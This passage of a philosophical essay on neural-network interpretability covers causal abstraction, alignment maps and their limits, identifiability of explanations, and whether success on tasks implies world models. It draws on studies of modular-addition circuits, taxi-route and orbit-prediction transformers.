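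The content of these states is also uncertain. In the tasks about days, the day is the answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, so the state might represent Thursday or only prepare the word "Thursday". They acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly. They leave studying the intermediate quantities that a model uses to reach an answer, such as an object's shape when it predicts the object's weight, to later work.

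## Mathematical results on how freely a network can be matched to an algorithm

In the sameness network, swapping the values of h₃ and h₄ between inputs changes the answer as we would expect if the network compared the shapes, compared the faces and then compared the two results. The proposed content of h₃ and h₄ depends on the claim that the network follows this algorithm. If we could match the same network to any other algorithm by choosing a clever enough translation, that claim would be no better supported than countless rivals. Philosophers raised this worry about computation in general long before anyone raised it about neural networks.

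### Putnam, Searle and a cup of tea

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical system can be mapped to almost any computation. For example, Searle thought the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches a run of the word processor WordStar.

To see how the argument works, suppose a program passes through the states P, Q, P and R while a cup of tea cools from 80° to 75°, 71° and 68°. We can let 80° and 71° stand for P, 75° for Q and 68° for R. The tea then passes through the program's states in the right order, so it runs the program under this mapping and would run a different program under a different mapping.

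The usual reply is that this mapping covers only what happened. A program also determines what a computer running it would have done with a different input, but the mapping doesn't specify what the tea would have done. In 1996, the philosopher David Chalmers added the requirement that if a program's state has several components, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the program requires. Geiger and colleagues try to make this causal requirement precise.

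### Matching under intervention

They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. Let N be the network, A the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. A function τ translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

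τ(result of running N under i) = result of running A under ω(i)

We get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg used a similar commuting diagram to define world models, but theirs involved no interventions.

The algorithm for the sameness task needs only one operation, EQ, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. The algorithm calculates B₁ = EQ(A₁, A₂) for the shapes, B₂ = EQ(A₃, A₄) for the faces and C = EQ(B₁, B₂) for the answer. The table shows how Geiger and colleagues match these variables to units.

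| Variable | Meaning when it is 1 | Units | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ to A₄ | A diamond or a smile | x₁ to x₄ | Same value as the input |
| B₁ | The shapes match | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if h₁ = h₂, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | The faces match | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if h₃ = h₄, otherwise 0 |
| C | The pairs match | y | 1 if y ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |

The second hidden layer corresponds to no variable, because the algorithm ignores that much detail.

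For example, on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), setting h₃ and h₄ to the values they take when the faces differ changed the network's answer to "yes", which translates to C = 1. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets B₂ to 0. B₁ is already 0 because the shapes differ, so C = EQ(0, 0) = 1, and the algorithm agrees with the network.

The translation holds only for values that real inputs can produce. No input makes both h₃ and h₄ equal 1. If we set them both to 1 ourselves, the table translates this as "the faces match", but the network treats it as a difference. On (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, k₂ and k₄ both become 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the answer is "no". The definition of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues use excludes states that no input can produce.

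### Changing the variables

Few trained networks are this tidy. Suppose u is 1 when the shapes differ, v is 1 when the faces differ, and a network stores them in two units as

p = (u − v)/√2 and q = (u + v)/√2

Neither unit represents the shapes or the faces alone, so swapping either unit's value alters both. Rotating the axes by 45° separates the two, giving u = (p + q)/√2 for the shapes and v = (q − p)/√2 for the faces. To swap only the faces, we calculate u and v, replace v, and convert back to p and q. An alignment map is a reversible function that changes the variables in this way.

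Geiger and others needed such a map in 2024 for a network that had learned the sameness task from examples. They found no groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating the activation space. Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until swapping values of the new variables changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The map's score, called interchange accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

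Once we allow changes of variables, though, it's hard to say where to stop. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the sameness task. It has a variable D₁ = EQ(A₁, A₂), which nothing else uses. Another variable, D₂, takes all four inputs and works out the final answer in a single step, and C simply copies D₂. This circuit never compares the faces separately, yet it turns into the original algorithm if we define

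B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = EQ(D₁, D₂)

For a diamond, a circle and two smiling faces, D₁ and the answer D₂ are both 0, so B₂ = EQ(0, 0) = 1, which correctly indicates that the faces match. The definition works backwards from the answer. If the shapes differ and the pairs don't match, the faces must be the same.

Interventions on the original algorithm also have counterparts in the second circuit, but these are more complicated. Setting B₁ to 0 in the original algorithm means changing one value. In the second circuit, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that gives 1 when the faces differ and ignores the shapes. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a representation in this circuit can't be just a set of points in its space of states. We would have to identify it with an operation on the circuit, which is very different from the usual idea of a vehicle.

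According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an exact match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires an alignment like the one in the table, which gives each variable its own units.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we put no limit on the alignment map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

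- The possible inputs are countable, so that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activation vectors.
- In every layer, each possible answer has an activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
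- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as interventions use only values the network produces on some input.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It gives every input its own number. The map takes the activation vector that an input produces and sets each of the new variables to that input's number. Any one variable then identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. There are always enough numbers, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many inputs.

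Suppose we swap B₂ from input 42 into a run on input 17. One variable then contains 42 and the rest contain 17. No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activation vector it corresponds to. We calculate what the algorithm would output with B₁ from input 17 and B₂ from input 42. If the output is "no", we pair the mixture with an unused activation vector from which the network also outputs "no". There is a continuous region of such vectors, so every mixture can have its own.

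In this construction, the network supplies little more than activation vectors for each answer, and whoever builds the map has already worked out what the algorithm would do in every case. The cup of tea example had the same problem, but here the match holds even under interventions, which were supposed to solve it. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument.

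The sameness network doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because two smiling faces and two frowning faces both leave h₃ and h₄ at 0. No alignment map, however complicated, could find a variable for "the first face is smiling" in its first hidden layer. Some algorithms therefore can't be matched to a network that discards information. Transformers seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct, if we ignore numerical rounding.

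### What the maps achieved in practice

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps by training. They first used small networks that had learned a version of the sameness task in which each of the four items is a list of four numbers. They compared three kinds of map: choosing individual units, rotating the activation space, and passing the activations through a reversible neural network of up to ten layers.

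With rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched the earlier layers well but the third much less well. A researcher would normally take this as evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. With the most complex maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. These maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights.

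One algorithm copies the first item into a variable and then works out the answer in one step. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with every map, even the complex ones. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the information about the first item seemed to be present. Either way, the theorem's claim about "any algorithm" is much stronger than what the experiments showed.

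They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Using complex maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy in models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task.

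The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these untrained models. An alignment map changes nothing until someone swaps a value, so without a swap an untrained model still fails to name the right person. First checking that a network can do the task would exclude these cases. The results for networks that do solve the task are more troubling, because complex maps erase differences that simpler maps reveal.

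Simpler maps also began to work as training went on. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's improvement, so they were a much better indicator that the model had changed.

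### Should the maps be linear?

The theorem no longer applies if researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and the Pythia results suggest that how well linear maps fit depends on what a network has learned. But this restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real representations, while those who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

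How serious this is depends on how often networks encode variables non-linearly. In 2024, Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. A symbol that appears in two positions might contribute 1 and 0.01 along the same direction, and no rotation can separate the two contributions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. The circle that represents the days of the week isn't one, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it. Sutter and colleagues, however, think the evidence for non-linear encoding is already strong.

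Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender and affects nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that this unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while the model's own direction for number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Replacing only the "man" vector's component along the diagonal between the two directions with that of the "woman" vector gives (0, 1). The number value is now plural, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

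Makelov and colleagues' illusion also relied on a combined direction, but its second part was a pathway that never varied on real inputs. Here the model uses the number direction all the time, though never to respond to gender. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

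In the thought experiment, the model's ordinary behaviour would reveal the mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But this check can't detect a false algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

Another option is to allow every map but prefer simple ones. Researchers tried to balance accuracy against complexity for probes too, but never agreed on how much weight to give each. Sutter and colleagues say that the results for Pythia incline them towards linear encoding, but that they can't justify this formally. Simplicity also depends on how we describe a map. The change of variables that turned the second circuit into the original algorithm used only a single EQ. It isn't linear in ordinary arithmetic, but it is in the arithmetic of bits, where 1 + 1 = 0 and EQ(a, b) is a + b + 1. So a rule that favours simple maps might well allow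 this change of variables, even though the rule was meant to exclude it.

### Predicting what a network will do next

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map matches to it, because anyone with such a map can control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is explanatory. Besides explaining the behaviour we have already seen, we usually want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, and tasks usually include many more cases than anyone has written down.

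Suppose a child solves the sameness task with shapes and faces, and we say that she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If we are right, and she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, because she can apply the same comparison to the arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that her internal state represented, at best, sameness in some narrower range of things.

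Geiger and colleagues cite similar tests on language models. In 2025, Huang and others used only linear maps to locate variables in a model, and could then predict its behaviour on variations of a task. For example, if a model can tell whether a price lies between two numbers, a researcher can restate the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used.

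One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names, and its interchange accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Their theorem doesn't imply that a map will work on new inputs, because the map in the proof requires complete knowledge of every input and of the network. They describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting.

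However, the value of a test on new inputs depends on which inputs are chosen. The 100% scores in untrained models also came from sentences that were not used to train the maps, and the problem appeared only when the test used new names. A researcher who tests a map on more sentences of the same kind may learn very little.

Prediction also matters for deciding whether a network misrepresents its input. Suppose a network follows the sameness algorithm except for one pair of differing faces, which puts its later layers in the state they are normally in when the faces match. Another algorithm, which counts that pair as matching, fits the network perfectly, and under it the network makes no error. So to say that the network misrepresents the two faces, as seems natural, we have to prefer the sameness algorithm even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference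 could be reasonable if the simpler algorithm predicts more, or if the larger system treats the network's answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Training on labelled examples corrects a network in this way.

This reply is more than practical, although Geiger and colleagues encourage a merely practical reading when they tie claims about representation to our explanatory aims. We choose which new inputs to care about, but our interests don't affect whether the map's predictions succeed on them. For example, they don't affect whether the map for Juana and Kristi works for other names.

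### More than one explanation

Even severe restrictions on the maps between network and algorithm may leave many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every possible explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and learned XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. More than one algorithm can compute XOR.

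In one search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that perfectly matched the algorithms' intermediate variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. In the other, they started from the network and looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations, or some 45,500 in total.

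Larger networks had more explanations. The table gives the median number per network for networks trained on a single logical operation.

| Units in each hidden layer | Interpretations of circuits | Matches to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve this ambiguity.

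These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. Dividing its values between 0 and 1 shows whether at least one input is 1, and dividing them between 1 and 2 shows whether both are. Méloux and colleagues count different logical labels for a unit as different interpretations, but here both labels are true and a later unit could use either fact. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, though a realist could accept that a network stores something twice. When they trained networks on several operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to about four operations. Large language models do many things at once, so they may be less ambiguous than these networks, but nobody can run an exhaustive search on one to check.

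### Does realism need a unique answer?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence, given certain assumptions, allows only one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks and calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". A realist who says a network uses a particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

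The paper's simplest example is a system that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose we look for the part responsible by setting everything else to 0. A alone reproduces the system's behaviour, and so do B alone and the two together. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are exactly alike. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output changes to 1. It would stay 0 if only B mattered, so that explanation is wrong. The same test on B rules out A alone, which leaves only the explanation with both units.

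More varied interventions can therefore remove some of the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. Evidence always leaves a set of explanations that fit everything tested so far, and a new kind of test may rule some of them out.

Requiring a single explanation is still too strong, because a realist only needs the surviving explanations to agree on the content in question. If every surviving explanation of a network included a variable for whether the faces match, we could be confident that the network represents this, even if we couldn't say which units do so.

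When surviving explanations disagree about content, this is more serious for an artificial network than for a brain. Neuroscientists can reasonably hope that better instruments will help them choose between two theories. But researchers can already read and change every number in an artificial network, so if two algorithms fit every possible intervention equally well, they have no hidden part of the mechanism left to examine.

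A realist could then appeal to how the network was trained. On Shea's account, a system can represent something only if it has a task function, which a network usually gets from training. This gives a principled reason to deny that randomly initialised models represent who is giving the mango to whom, however high their interchange accuracy. But training sets a standard for the network's outputs, and two algorithms that produce the same outputs meet it equally well. To choose between them, the realist would have to show that training shaped one set of internal states because of what those states contributed to success. This requires evidence about how the states developed, which the finished network doesn't provide.

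## What success and failure on tasks show about internal representations

Researchers who disagree about what a network's internal states mean can look at its performance instead. Proponents of the argument from competence claim that a system that succeeds widely enough in some domain must contain a model of that domain, because nothing else would explain the success. Critics conclude that a network lacks such a model if it fails at tasks the model would make easy.

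### Why success might require a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the argument from competence in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing anything. Poldrack argues in *The physics of representation* (2020) that adaptive behaviour requires representations, because the world contains too many possible situations to memorise.

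Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph of a cat with about 1.5 million pixels. Each pixel can have one of 256 levels of grey, so there are 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible pictures, far more than there are atoms in the universe. No system could store a response to each one. Computer scientists call this exponential growth in the number of possible inputs the curse of dimensionality. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves adaptively must contain internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world.

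The numbers rule out a complete table of responses, but they don't show what the network uses instead. Poldrack partly credits the success of image networks to their inductive biases, meaning their tendency to learn some functions more readily than others. For example, many units in these networks combine only a small patch of neighbouring pixels, which suits a world made of solid objects. This structure is part of the wiring and doesn't vary with the input. A large collection of crude rules could also cover a huge number of pictures without storing any of them.

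An older mathematical version of the argument has a bigger gap. It rests on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which many people take to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller always responds to the same state in the same way. Even a controller that gave the same response to every state would meet that condition.

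### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities, so it predicts the results of actions rather than only describing the current state.

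The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent may be imperfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance on every goal up to depth n. With a failure rate δ of 0.25, for example, it must succeed at least 60% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time. Given all this, the agent's policy, meaning its choices in every situation, fixes an estimate P̂ of each probability such that

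|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as a perfect one on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. At depth 10,001, it is at most 0.01.

To illustrate the method, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. We ask a perfect agent to press the button ten times and give it a choice of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and it picks the one it is more likely to achieve.

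| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The agent switches between r = 2 and r = 3, which it would do only if the door opened between about 26% and 36% of the time. We can therefore estimate how often the door opens just by watching the agent choose. More presses narrow the range, but an imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens it.

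The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if perfect, put no limits on what the probabilities could be. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and we can't infer from that how often any action works.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

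Several papers relax or question the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. It also describes an exception. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a specified family of tasks.

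Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal can't keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 5%, their method guarantees an error of at most about 0.025, compared with 0.10 from the original formula. But it takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can confirm that an agent has learned a probability the tester already knows but can't discover what the agent has learned about an unfamiliar environment.

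### A recoverable model need not be an internal state

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term in this broad sense. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan.

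A realist needs more than the theorem, because it would also apply to an agent that was only an enormous table listing an action for every goal and every possible history, provided the actions were good enough. We could run the door test on this table and recover a figure close to 30%, even though no entry is about how often the door opens. The figure emerges only when our procedure compares many entries.

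Li and colleagues, who define world models by a commuting diagram, give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far. Such a program would be easy to write, since there are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves and the table would fit on any computer. A similar table could play perfectly. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so they define a world model by a network's internal states rather than its accuracy.

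Richens and colleagues argue that because activations produce the policy, the activations of a capable agent must encode the model too. This is true of the activations across all possible goals taken together, but it doesn't follow that any one state of the agent represents the door's 30%. An experimenter could test for this by intervening. If the agent stores the figure in one place, changing it to 60% should shift every decision that involves the door. In the table, the experimenter would have to rewrite the relevant entries one by one.

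Richens and colleagues worry that this sort of test is circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited model already assumes that it has a causal model. But the experimenter only predicts that the agent will adapt, and that prediction can fail, as it would for the table.

### Behaviour that a table cannot explain

Yetman argues that some behaviour of language models can't come from a look-up table. A table returns only what someone has put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Some critics seem to think of language models as look-up tables. Emily Bender and others wrote in 2021 that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences from its training data. Yetman points out that this could describe the model's task, which is to continue text according to its statistics, or its method, which would be retrieval.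 It is an alternative to explaining the model's behaviour by internal representations only if it describes the method.

Part of Yetman's evidence is that Othello-GPT still made legal moves when its training left out a quarter of all possible games. The rest comes from a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. Because the model might have memorised the codes from its training text, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours. The right name was then among the top three answers 36% of the time.

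The hit rate of about a third is modest, but the rotation didn't lower it. The rotated pairs were unlikely to be in the training text, so memorised pairs can't explain the result. The relations between colours were the main thing the two versions had in common.

Someone who defends the lookup-table view can reply that the table might also match similar inputs. Suppose a translation program stores words by their letter pairs. Even if "kitty" isn't in its table, the program can translate it as *chaton* because it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman answers that a program that compares inputs with stored features is already using representations. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that there are any representations, but this program represents letter pairs at most, not cats.

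Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can settle the matter. Suppose Maha sets out to pick up her children from school on her way home from work, which she has never done before. If we know only that she got home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or taken every right turn and happened to reach the school. If she gets home without them, she may still have had a perfect map but found every road to the school closed.

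### How a network learned to add on a circle

One small network shows the difference between a memorized table of answers and a general method unusually clearly, because researchers worked out what was happening inside it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and others trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those but did badly on the rest. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

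A table of the training pairs would be no help with the other 70%. Nanda and others found that the network used trigonometry. It places each number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

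Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. It doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder, because going all the way round a circle leads back to the same point.

With k = 1 alone, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the next number scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97. Removing these five frequencies ruined the network's answers, while removing everything else did not make them worse.

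This is about as good an example as there is of a network using a structural correspondence. Positions on the circles mirror the relations among numbers in modular arithmetic. The network's later steps depend on those positions, and its answers are correct because of this correspondence.

Nanda and others also found that the circles began to form long before the network did well on unseen pairs, while memorised answers still dominated its output. Anyone who judged the network by its test scores would have concluded that it had only a table of memorised answers, when it had already learned part of a general method.

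Other researchers found that networks can solve the problem in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and others showed that a network with a slightly different architecture averages the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint depends on a + b, but if the points are on opposite sides, the midpoint falls near the centre and gives little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other circles. Gavin McCracken and others argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Researchers couldn't have worked out which method a network used from its perfect performance alone. All these accounts agree that the numbers lie on circles, which is enough to support realism about internal representations.

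### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Failures raise the opposite question. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or east. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

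Between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest. But a high share of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

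They therefore used two stricter tests. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations, and the compression score measures how well a model's outputs reflect this. The distinction score measures how well the model identifies continuations that are legal from one position but not from another.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
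|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's routes. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so random errors don't explain these flaws.

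The flaws had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% hardly any routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with half of its turns replaced.

The distinction scores are harder to interpret for the models trained on shortest routes. A continuation counts as accepted only if the model gives every turn a probability above 1%. A model trained on efficient routes should give a legal turn that leads the wrong way a probability below 1%, whatever it has learned about the streets. The compression scores are stronger evidence against an accurate internal map, since the best route from an intersection to the destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the intersection.

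The same paper tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different verdicts on the same new clue depending on which set came before it.

### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

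They then tested what the network learned easily by retraining copies of it on 100 tiny data sets. Each had 100 examples labelled by a simple function of the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that organised orbits by these quantities should predict similar labels for planets in similar states. This network often failed to do so, and it often gave similar predictions for planets in different states.

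In another test, the researchers retrained the network to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true state as input recovered Newton's law every time.

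Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that were current in mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to apply it. These results are also weak evidence about the far more capable models released since.

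In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit network for the cause of its failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because the network represented distances poorly, it was unlikely to learn a law that depends on them.

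Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more stable. They varied the number of past positions given to each model, and used linear probes to look for Newton's forces and the dimensions of the ellipse that Kepler's laws describe.

| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
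| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

The network with a long memory seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued the curve, and it made the better long-range predictions. The network that saw two positions had to work differently. Over a short time step Δt, a planet of mass 1 moves approximately according to

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × Δt²

A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one accurately without computing something close to the force. Success on a task is better evidence of a particular model when there are few other ways to succeed.

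The setup was simpler than the original one, and probes can't show that either network used what the probes found. But the study changes how we should interpret the earlier failure, because a network without Newton's model may have Kepler's, which most people would count as a model of planetary motion.

### Many local rules

Vafa and colleagues suggest that their networks rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that work for one task and fail on others. They cite two studies from 2024 that found what the researchers called a bag of heuristics inside a network. One examined Othello-GPT. The other, by Yaniv Nikankin and others, examined arithmetic in language models and found units that each follow a simple rule, such as becoming active when the answer is in a certain range. Such rules could combine to produce an answer. For example, if one unit favours answers between 150 and 159 and another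 favours answers that end in 6, together they pick out 156 without either one doing the addition.

This kind of explanation is a more serious challenge to realism than the look-up table, because a large set of rules can handle inputs that the network has never seen. But it only challenges the claim that the network has one coherent model, and the network could still have representations without one. For example, a unit that favours answers ending in 6 carries information about the answer, affects the output and can be wrong. Othello-GPT may use local rules to work out who owns each disc, and the editing experiments showed that its later layers use the result.

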